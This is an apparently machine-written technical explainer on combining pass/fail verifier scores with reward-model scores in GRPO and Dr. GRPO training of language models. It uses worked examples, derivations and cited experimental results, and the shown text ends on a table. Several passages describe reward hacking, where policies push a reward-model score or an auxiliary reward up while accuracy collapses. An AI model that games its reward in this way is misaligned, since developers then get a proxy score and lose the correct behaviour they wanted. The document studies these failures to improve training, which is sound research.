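# Combining pass/fail verifier scores and reward-model scores in one reinforcement-learning update

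## Verifier scores, reward-model scores and the group-relative update

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The two main kinds of scorer are verifiers and reward models. A verifier returns 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), for instance by matching a final answer against a reference or by running code against unit tests. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on human preferences to give any response a real-valued score. A developer who wants responses that are both correct and pleasant to read may use both. But the algorithm takes only one number per response, so the developer must combine the two scores, and how they do this determines what the model learns.

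Suppose that a model answers the same mathematics problem four times, with these invented scores:

| Response | What it is like | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, clearly explained | 1 | 4 |
| B | correct, but garbled | 1 | 0 |
| C | wrong, but polished | 0 | 7 |
| D | wrong, plainly written | 0 | 3 |

The verifier scores B higher than C, but the reward model scores C seven points higher than B. A single update has to make each response more or less likely.

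### What each scorer measures

The policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable parameters. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. A group is the set of rollouts sampled for one prompt and compared with each other, so A to D form a group of four.

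Verifiers can match a response against a known answer, execute generated code, or check format or similar constraints (Mroueh, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2025). A mathematics verifier usually parses the proposed answer into a number or a symbolic expression, simplifies it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference (Tao, Kulikov et al., *Hybrid Reinforcement*, 2025). Every token in the response, from the first line of reasoning to the final answer, then gets the same score of 1 or 0.

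A reward model has a less direct link to its subject. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers took a language model, removed its output layer, and trained it to produce a single number $s(x,y)$ by minimizing this loss over all the ranked pairs:

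$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a person prefers one item to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Tao and colleagues give the same loss for the reward models of 2025.

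This loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) notes that adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to the score leaves the training objective unchanged, because $C(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. The InstructGPT researchers therefore set the zero point with a constant that brought the average score of human-written demonstrations to 0. A single constant does not fix the zero point for each prompt. If the preference data compare mathematics answers only with other mathematics answers and code only with other code, then, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two domains.

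The difference between two responses' reward-model scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, a gap of 3 to 95%, and the seven points between C and B to 99.9%. A verifier's score of 1 means that an answer is equivalent to the reference. Neither training procedure determines how many log-odds of human preference should count as equal to a correct answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that any monotonic transformation of the reward works equally well for picking the better of two responses, so a reward model can rank responses perfectly and still have a scale that makes no sense when its scores are added to a verifier's.

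The loss doesn't keep the score within limits either. For a pair with a known winner, $-\log\sigma$ of the gap keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) reports that the distribution of scores swung widely during reward-model training, and adds a penalty resembling L2 regularization to stabilize it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another common remedy, a penalty on a non-zero mean score, which addresses the offset but not the spread. The score can also drift a long way once a policy trains against it. In one run by Tao and colleagues with a reward model as the only scorer, the mean score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy fell to almost nothing. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not.

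### From scores to an update

The number that the update needs is the advantage, a signed quantity that says how strongly to raise or lower the probability of a rollout. Older methods, chiefly Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compute it with the help of a value model, another large network that estimates how much reward to expect. Zhihong Shao and colleagues dispensed with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The idea is to compare each rollout with its own group. If the $G$ rollouts for a prompt have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

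$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation.

The algorithm then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

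Here $|y_i|$ is the length of the rollout in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. When the advantage is positive, raising the ratio improves the objective until it reaches $1+\varepsilon$, where clipping removes any further gain. When the advantage is negative, lowering the ratio improves the objective until it reaches $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes distance from a fixed reference model. The rewards enter the formula only through $A_i$, so any scheme for combining two scores must do so in the advantage or before it is computed.

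DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with a learned reward model rather than a verifier. It sampled 64 responses to each question, scored them with the model, and argued that comparing responses within a group suits reward models because they learn from comparisons on the same question. Subtracting the group mean cancels the arbitrary $C(x)$ exactly, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the unit, so neither affects the result when there is a single reward-model score. This does not automatically hold when a second score is added.

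Later work on mathematics mostly replaced the reward model with a verifier, and often dropped the penalty on distance. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, uses a rule-based verifier, divides by the standard deviation, and has no penalty. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why the penalty can be dropped. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it saw in training, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text, whereas a rule that checks an answer is equally valid on any text. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds a reward model alongside the verifier brings back the problem that the penalty was meant to control.

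The same researchers proposed the main variant of GRPO, which they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = r_i - m.$$

Liu and colleagues object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail. They also removed the division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a 0/1 verifier, ordinary GRPO kept lengthening its responses after the reward had begun to level off, and Dr. GRPO did not. Since they made both changes together and attribute the length effect to the length term, the test provides little evidence about the effect of the standard deviation alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that DeepSeek-V3.2 also leaves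 out the standard deviation.

Across the four responses, the verifier scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the reward-model scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. When each score is used alone, its advantages are calculated from its own mean and standard deviation.

| Response | Verifier, GRPO | Verifier, no std. dev. | Reward model, GRPO | Reward model, no std. dev. |
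|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.5 | +1.4 | +3.5 |
| D | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so the verifier and the reward model produce advantages of similar size. Without that division, the reward model's contribution to the update for B and C is seven times the verifier's.

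### The arithmetic of a pass/fail score

The verifier's half of that table follows from one quantity, the share $p$ of rollouts in the group that pass. The mean of the verdicts is $p$. A share $p$ of them lies at distance $1-p$ from the mean and a share $1-p$ at distance $p$, so the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is largest when half the group passes, where it equals 0.5. A reward model's standard deviation has no such ceiling; in the example it is already five times as large. Dividing the two possible deviations by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the advantages that Mroueh derives:

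$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves the same formulas for a finite group with its observed pass share. If one rollout in eight passes, it receives an advantage of 2.65 and each of the seven failures receives −0.38. If seven in eight pass, each pass receives 0.38 and the one failure receives −2.65. The rarer outcome gets the stronger push, upward for a pass and downward for a failure, and the pushes in a group always sum to zero.

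These figures and all later worked figures use a standard deviation that divides the sum of squares by $G$. Some software divides by $G-1$, which makes the advantages a little smaller. For example, the single pass in eight receives 2.47 instead of 2.65. The difference is larger in a group of two, where a pass and a failure receive ±0.71 instead of ±1.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that a prompt's gradient under GRPO is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to $p(1-p)$. If prompts are otherwise alike, one with one pass in eight then counts for 44% as much as one with an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO. The division therefore raises the relative weight of hard and easy prompts, but they still count for less than prompts with pass rates near one half.

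In a uniform group, where every rollout passes or every rollout fails, the verifier contributes nothing to the update, because each verdict equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero; Mroueh puts it under the square root. Uniform groups are common when a problem is hard for the policy. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two in three groups of eight rollouts will contain only failures. Some developers discard uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that keeps a group only if it has at least one correct and one incorrect response. This saves computation on the update, but the model learns nothing from the discarded prompts.

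### Why developers want both

One argument for adding a reward model is that the verifier provides no signal when every response in a group gets the same score. If all four responses in the example had failed, the verifier's advantages would all be zero, while the reward model's would stay as they are in the table. Another argument is that a verifier that checks only the final answer ignores the reasoning. A response can earn full reward for a right answer reached through flawed reasoning, or reason well and get no reward because of a mistake in the last line.

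Verifiers also misjudge the answers themselves. Tao and colleagues measured how often this happens on 250 mathematics problems selected because their answers are hard to check. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The researchers scored these with three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. For the reward model, they counted a response as accepted if its score reached a threshold, and tried four thresholds. In the table, recall is the share of correct responses that the scorer accepts, precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the scorer accepts.

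| Scorer | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 53.6% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| math_verify (verl) | 83.7% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| math_verify (library) | 67.6% | 38.6% | 1.6% | 96.1% |
| general-verifier (language model) | 70.9% | 49.5% | 6.3% | 89.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 73.2% | 91.7% | 46.4% | 67.7% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 75.6% | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% |
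| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 74.9% | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 71.9% | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% |

The best checker, the version of math_verify included in the training library verl, accepted no wrong responses but rejected almost a third of the correct ones. The figures imply that about half of the 750 responses were correct, so it rejected some 120 correct responses. At a threshold of 1, the reward model accepted nearly all the correct responses but also almost half of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 reduced the share of wrong responses accepted to 18%, but the reward model then accepted fewer correct responses than math_verify did.

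The reward model is worse than the verifier at judging correctness, even on problems chosen because verifiers handle them badly, and the gap is probably wider on ordinary problems with clean numerical answers. The choice of verifier also matters a lot, since recall among the rule-based ones ranges from 10% to 68%. The description of the comparison omits how the researchers determined which responses were correct, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

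A reward model provides an ordering of responses. In a separate check, Tao and colleagues took the rollouts from one training step and measured how well AceMath-7B-RM separated passes from failures within each group that contained both. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass outscores a randomly chosen failure, for which chance is 0.5. The median across groups was 0.92 and the mean was 0.79. In 13.7% of groups the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, so the reward model's ranking was close to chance. The invented group of four has an AUROC of 0.25, because only one of its four pass-failure pairs, A and D, is in the right order. It is a stress test for the combination methods and does not represent a typical group.

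Even a good reward model can reach only modest accuracy on matters of taste. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### Two places where the scores can meet

"Mixing" the two scorers can mean two things. A developer may assign them to different prompts, say a verifier to mathematics and a reward model to letters and advice, and train on a batch that contains both. Each group of responses then has one scorer, so each response gets one score, and the question is how much each group contributes to the common update.

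Both scorers may also rate the same response, as with A to D. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses a verdict on the answer and a learned score for the quality of the reasoning, computes an advantage from each, and adds the two. Another option is to add the scores first and compute one advantage from the total. The order matters a lot for B and C, because their scores differ by seven points on one scale and by one point on the other.

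## Adding the two scores with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine a verifier with a reward model is to give each score a fixed weight, add the weighted scores, and train on the total. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues describe this as common practice, though they also found that the weights do not always produce the intended behavior. Let $v_i$ be the verifier's score for response $i$, $s_i$ the reward model's score, and $w_v$ and $w_r$ the two weights. Sum-then-normalize computes

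$$t_i = w_v v_i + w_r s_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{t_i - \bar t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\bar t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals in the group.

From here on, the worked example uses reward-model scores that disagree more with the verifier. A and B are still correct, and C and D are still wrong, but the reward model now scores A at 2, B at 4, C at 8 and D at 6. Both wrong answers now score higher than both correct ones, whereas A previously scored higher than D, so only the verifier scores can put the correct answers ahead. With both weights set to 1, the calculation is as follows.

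| Response | Verifier | Reward model | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | −1.39 |
| B (correct) | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 8 | 8 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 6 | 6 | +0.5 | +0.28 |

The totals have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80. Both correct answers have negative advantages, so the update makes them less likely and the two wrong answers more likely. Correctness adds one point to the total, but the reward-model scores differ by as much as six.

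### Effective weights

The weights in the formula are nominal. To see how much each score really counts, write each score's deviation from its group mean as its standard deviation times a standardized score $z$, which has a standard deviation of 1 by construction. The advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{w_v\sigma_v\, z^{v}_i + w_r\sigma_r\, z^{s}_i}{\sigma_t}.$$

The two standardized scores are on the same scale, so the effective weights $w_v\sigma_v$ and $w_r\sigma_r$ determine how much each one contributes. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) derives the same expression, but includes the common denominator $\sigma_t$ in the effective weight. In the example, the verifier's standard deviation is 0.5 and the reward model's is 2.24, so with equal nominal weights the reward model counts about 4.5 times as much. Multiplying both nominal weights by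 the same number changes nothing, because $\sigma_t$ grows by the same factor, so only the ratio between them matters.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the imbalance as a correlation between each reward and the advantage. Let $R_i$ now stand for one weighted score, $\sigma_i$ for its standard deviation, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ for the sum of the covariances between $R_i$ and the other scores. Their Theorem 1 is

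$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}.$$

The proof follows from the definition of the advantage as the total, minus a constant, divided by $\sigma$. Its covariance with $R_i$ is therefore $(\sigma_i^2 + X_i)/\sigma$. The first term is there because $R_i$ is part of the total, and the second because the other scores may be correlated with $R_i$. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing this covariance by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation. Ichihara and colleagues state the theorem for infinitely large groups. In a finite group, the identity holds with that group's own variances and covariances, so the correlation changes from group to group.

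When the scores are uncorrelated, $X_i$ is zero and the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If the verifier scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward-model scores have a standard deviation of 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 + 25} \approx 5.02$. The verifier's correlation with the advantage is about 0.10 and the reward model's is about 0.995, so the update is almost the same as it would be without the verifier.

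Scores that judge the same response are rarely uncorrelated, and the covariance term can matter more than the ratio of standard deviations. For two scores with effective weights $a_v$ and $a_r$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the theorem becomes

$$\operatorname{Corr}(v, A) = \frac{a_v + \rho\, a_r}{\sigma_t}.$$

In the example, $\rho$ is −0.89 because the reward model scores the wrong answers higher. With equal nominal weights, the verifier's correlation with the advantage is $(0.5 - 2.0)/1.80 = -0.83$, so the update moves against the verifier's score even though that score is part of the reward. If the reward model had instead given the two correct answers 8 and 6 and the two wrong ones 2 and 4, $\rho$ would be +0.89 and the verifier's correlation would be +0.93, with the same effective weights. An overweighted reward model therefore does little damage in groups where it agrees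 with the verifier and causes trouble in groups where the two disagree.

The covariance also affects the denominator, $\sigma_t$. *CorrGRPO* (2026) notes that the variance of the total is the sum of every entry in the rewards' covariance matrix, so a single reward on a large scale can dominate it. In the paper's example with three rewards, the variance of the third makes up about 91% of that sum. Positive correlations between rewards increase $\sigma_t$ and shrink the advantages, while negative correlations do the opposite. When the verifier and reward-model scores disagree, they partly cancel, so the totals lie close together, and dividing by $\sigma_t$ scales these small differences up to unit standard deviation.

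### Choosing weights for one group

A developer who sees the correct answers pushed down will want to raise the verifier's weight, $w_v$. A correct answer stays ahead of a wrong one only if $w_v$ exceeds the reward model's weight, $w_r$, times the gap between their reward-model scores. That gap is 6 for A and C, 4 for A and D and for B and C, and 2 for B and D, so $w_v/w_r$ must exceed 6 to keep every correct answer ahead. Ichihara and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that rescaling a reward can reverse the order in which GRPO ranks two responses.

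| Weights (verifier, reward model) | Effective weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 2.24 | −1.39 | −0.28 | +1.39 | +0.28 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.40 and 0.45 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 and 0.22 | +0.56 | +1.30 | −0.56 | −1.30 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, reward-model scores five times as large | 0.45 and 1.12 | −1.41 | −0.07 | +1.41 | +0.07 |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a ratio of 9 and give the intended result. Both correct answers go up, both wrong ones go down, and B, the correct answer with the higher reward-model score, goes up the most. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is only 4, so A ties with D and B ties with C. The update then raises one correct and one wrong answer and lowers the other two by the same amount, which means it contains no information about correctness. The developer can't detect this from the size of the advantages,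 because normalization makes them as large as in any other group.

### Why a fixed weight does not stay fixed

The last row of the table keeps the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but multiplies every reward-model score by five, as might happen if the spread of the scores grew during training. The correct answers fall behind again, and the ratio of weights needed to keep them ahead rises from 6 to 30. Because a reward model's score has no upper limit, no fixed ratio is large enough for every group the policy might produce.

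How often this happens in practice is less clear. Tao and colleagues observed a steep rise in the mean reward-model score when they trained on that score alone, but subtracting the group mean cancels any rise that all the responses share. The effect shown in the table would occur only if the score differences within a group grew. Those differences can also shrink, for example when a policy starts to produce nearly the same response every time.

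Girgis and colleagues recorded effective weights directly in a small simulated grid where an agent earned a reward for reaching a goal and penalties for stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. When the algorithm added the scores before normalizing, the effective weights of the two penalties were larger than the nominal ones and much noisier. About 150,000 steps into training, the effective weight of the less important of the goal and the lava penalty rose above that of the more important one. The experiment is only indirect evidence about fixed weights, because the algorithm adjusts the nominal weights as it trains and the agent is not a language model. It does show that the spread of scores within groups can vary enough to reverse a developer's priorities.

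The spread of the verifier's scores changes too. Their standard deviation within a group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that pass. In a group of eight, it falls from 0.50 when four responses pass to 0.33 when only one does. In a group of 64 with a single pass, it is 0.12. As a policy masters some prompts and keeps failing others, the verifier's effective weight falls on both kinds of prompt.

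The order of two responses depends on the nominal weights and the reward-model gap between them, so this decline does not by itself put any wrong answer ahead of a correct one. The number of pairs that the verifier can separate does change, however. Eight responses form 28 pairs. If four pass, 16 of those pairs contain one correct and one wrong answer, but if only one passes, just 7 do. The other 21 pairs differ only in their reward-model scores, so most comparisons in the group depend on style or whatever else the reward model measures. If no response passes, all 28 comparisons do.

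### When every answer is wrong

Suppose that all four responses fail, with the same reward-model scores as before. The verifier adds nothing to any total, and the deviations from the mean are $-3w_r$, $-w_r$, $+3w_r$ and $+w_r$. Their standard deviation is $2.24\,w_r$. Dividing one by the other cancels $w_r$:

$$A = (-1.34,\ -0.45,\ +1.34,\ +0.45) \quad \text{for every } w_r > 0.$$

A weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. The weight also cancels when every response passes, but then the reward model ranks correct answers, which is usually what the developer wants. In the all-wrong group, the update reinforces C for being the most polished wrong answer, as strongly as it would reinforce correct answers in a group that contained some.

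The cancellation is not exact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator. This constant matters only when the weighted spread is about as small as the constant itself. Sample code from Ichihara and colleagues sets it to 0.0001. In the example, a weight of 0.01 leaves a spread of 0.022, which is more than two hundred times as large.

Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, behaves differently. The next table gives the advantages of A, B, C and D in the original mixed group, where A and B are correct, and in the group where all four are wrong.

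| Group | Weights | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.9 and 0.1 | +0.56, +1.30, −0.56, −1.30 | +0.15, +0.35, −0.15, −0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.99 and 0.01 | +0.98, +1.02, −0.98, −1.02 | +0.465, +0.485, −0.465, −0.485 |
| All wrong | 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.34, −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 | −0.30, −0.10, +0.30, +0.10 |
| All wrong | 0.99 and 0.01 | −1.34, −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 | −0.03, −0.01, +0.03, +0.01 |

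Without the division by the standard deviation, cutting the reward model's weight to a tenth also cuts its influence in the all-wrong group to a tenth. At weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the typical advantage in the mixed group is about 21 times as large as in the all-wrong group. A developer who uses Dr. GRPO can therefore make the reward model's influence on uniform groups as small as they like.

Removing the division does not correct the imbalance inside a mixed group, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number does not change correlations. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same formula for Dr. GRPO as for GRPO. Removing the division also leaves the advantages exposed to changes in the scale of the reward-model scores. If those scores grow fivefold, GRPO's advantages in the all-wrong group stay the same, while those of Dr. GRPO at weights of 0.9 and 0.1 grow to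 ±1.5 and ±0.5. An advantage of ±1.5 is larger than any the verifier could contribute, since at a weight of 0.9 a pass and a failure differ by only 0.9.

Another remedy is to discard every group in which all responses fail. This stops the reward model from promoting wrong answers in those groups, but it also discards the only ranking of their responses, since the verifier scores them all the same. Some evidence suggests that ignoring such groups can hurt training even when the verifier is the only scorer. In a test of training from scratch, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that giving zero weight to groups without a success made one of its methods less accurate and less stable, and that changing the learning rate did not fix this.

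### Trials of fixed weights

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, includes an early comparison of verifier scores with and without reward-model scores added. Its researchers gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tried adding a reward model's scores to those points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They repeated the comparison at six strengths of the penalty on distance from the reference model. The verifier alone did better on GSM8K, and adding the reward-model scores made the average over all the benchmarks noisier. They advised other developers not to use the reward model's scores.

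That result is weak evidence about the cancellation in uniform groups, because the researchers used PPO. PPO normalizes advantages over a batch of different prompts, so it does not divide by the standard deviation of a group of wrong answers to one prompt. The researchers chose the value of 10 points based on pilot experiments and did not tune it further. With the four example responses, a ratio of 10 to 1 would score both correct answers above the wrong ones. Whether it did so on GSM8K depends on the spread of the reward-model scores, which the researchers did not report for this comparison.

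In 2025, Tao and colleagues tested fixed weights with GRPO as a baseline for their own method of combining a rule-based verifier with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. They gave the verifier a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The first column of results is the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with easily checked answers. The second is labeled only as hard to verify, but it appears to be accuracy on HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems on which they also compared verifiers with the reward model, because their own method has the same score on both. The two single-scorer rows come from the main experiment, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easy-to-verify problems.

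| Training reward | Easy to verify | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |

With the best of the three weights, the sum beat the verifier alone by 0.4 points on each measure, and it did worse with the other two. Tao and colleagues' method, which confines the reward-model scores to narrow ranges, reached 62.0 and 73.2. They conclude that naive addition dilutes both signals and destabilizes training.

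The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. All three sums stayed well above the 48.2 that the policy scored on the easy benchmarks before reinforcement learning, so none collapsed. The scores also don't follow the weight in an orderly way. A verifier weight of 0.9 is the closest of the three to using the verifier alone, yet it gave the lowest score on the easy benchmarks. Some of this is probably noise. With one response to each of 250 problems, the standard error on HardVerify-Math is about three points, which is larger than any difference among the sums.

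A bigger obstacle to interpreting the ablation is that its description omits how the researchers scaled the reward-model scores before adding them. Suppose they used raw scores with a standard deviation of 2.5 and chose weights that summed to 1. In a group split evenly between passes and failures, the effective weights would be 0.05 for the verifier and 2.25 for the reward model at the lowest verifier setting, and 0.45 and 0.25 at the highest. If they rescaled the scores first, the same three settings would produce different effective weights.

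These very different settings may have given similar results because the reward model generally agreed with the verifier. AceMath-7B-RM usually ranked passes above failures in Tao and colleagues' mixed groups, and training on it alone raised accuracy on the easy benchmarks by eight points. When passes tend to score higher than failures, the covariance term is positive and the update favors correct answers at almost any weight. The ablation is therefore a mild test, and the weights could matter far more with a reward model that often preferred wrong answers.

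Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, ran a much harsher test. They paired a correctness check with a second score that was also either 0 or 1, so neither could grow beyond 1 during training. The second score rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens in one setting and negative final answers in the other, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

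| Training reward | Short, Qwen3-1.7B | Short, Qwen3-4B | Negative, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |

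A weight of 0.9 on correctness prevented failure in only one of the four combinations. In the negative-answer setting, Li and colleagues also trained the smaller model with several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the second reward. Lower weights delayed the failure, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and a correctness reward of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for training on correctness alone.

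They attribute this to hard prompts on which no response is correct, where "the group standardization erases the auxiliary weight". A short calculation supports this explanation. In a group of eight with at least one correct answer, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average reward of at least 0.9/8, or 0.1125. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, so its advantage is always negative. Any direct push toward short or negative wrong answers must therefore come from groups in which every answer is wrong. The second reward can also encourage such answers indirectly, because it favors short correct answers over long ones, and a policy that learns to write very short responses may stop working problems out.

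The cancellation does not explain why the same weights worked for the larger model in the negative-answer setting. That model started with the lower pass@4, so it probably had more all-wrong groups early in training, though these may have become rare sooner. The Dr. GRPO results don't confirm or rule out the explanation, because the main comparison used Dr. GRPO only with equal weights. At equal weights, a wrong answer with the second property earns as much as a correct answer without it, so training can fail with or without the division. A Dr. GRPO run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would test the explanation directly.

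## Normalizing each score separately before adding

When an algorithm adds raw scores, each score's influence depends on how widely it varies within the group. Per-source normalization removes this dependence by standardizing each score within the group before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues published MO-GRPO, which does this, in September 2025. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA followed in January 2026 with GDPO, which has one more step.

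Suppose a group has $K$ scores per rollout. Let $r^k_i$ be score $k$ of rollout $i$, and let $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be that score's mean and standard deviation in the group. The calculation runs

$$z^k_i = \frac{r^k_i - m_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z^k_i, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{a_i - \bar a_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}.$$

MO-GRPO stops at $a_i$ and sets every weight to 1, mentioning other weights only as a possible extension. GDPO allows any weights and then normalizes $a_i$ to get $\hat A_i$, using the mean and standard deviation over all the rollouts in the training batch. The values of $a_i$ in each group sum to zero, so the batch mean is zero and only the division has an effect. The division stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds scores. Without it, four uncorrelated scores with weights of 1 would give advantages twice as large as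 one score does. GDPO reports a test in which some runs failed to converge without the batch step.

The change is easy to make because it affects only the function that computes advantages. Ichihara and colleagues show a version about ten lines long in the style of TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. Liu and colleagues provide GDPO implementations for TRL, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo-RL.

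### How many reward-model points a correct answer is worth

In the running example, A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 8 and 6. Standardizing each source separately gives verifier scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and reward-model scores of −1.34, −0.45, +1.34 and +0.45. The next table compares the old method with per-source normalization at three weights. It leaves out GDPO's batch step, which would multiply all four advantages by the same factor.

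| Method | Weights (verifier, reward model) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-then-normalize | 1 and 1 | −1.39 | −0.28 | +1.39 | +0.28 |
| Per-source normalization | 1 and 1 | −0.34 | +0.55 | +0.34 | −0.55 |
| Per-source normalization | 1 and 0.745 | 0.00 | +0.67 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| Per-source normalization | 1 and 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.78 | −0.33 | −0.78 |

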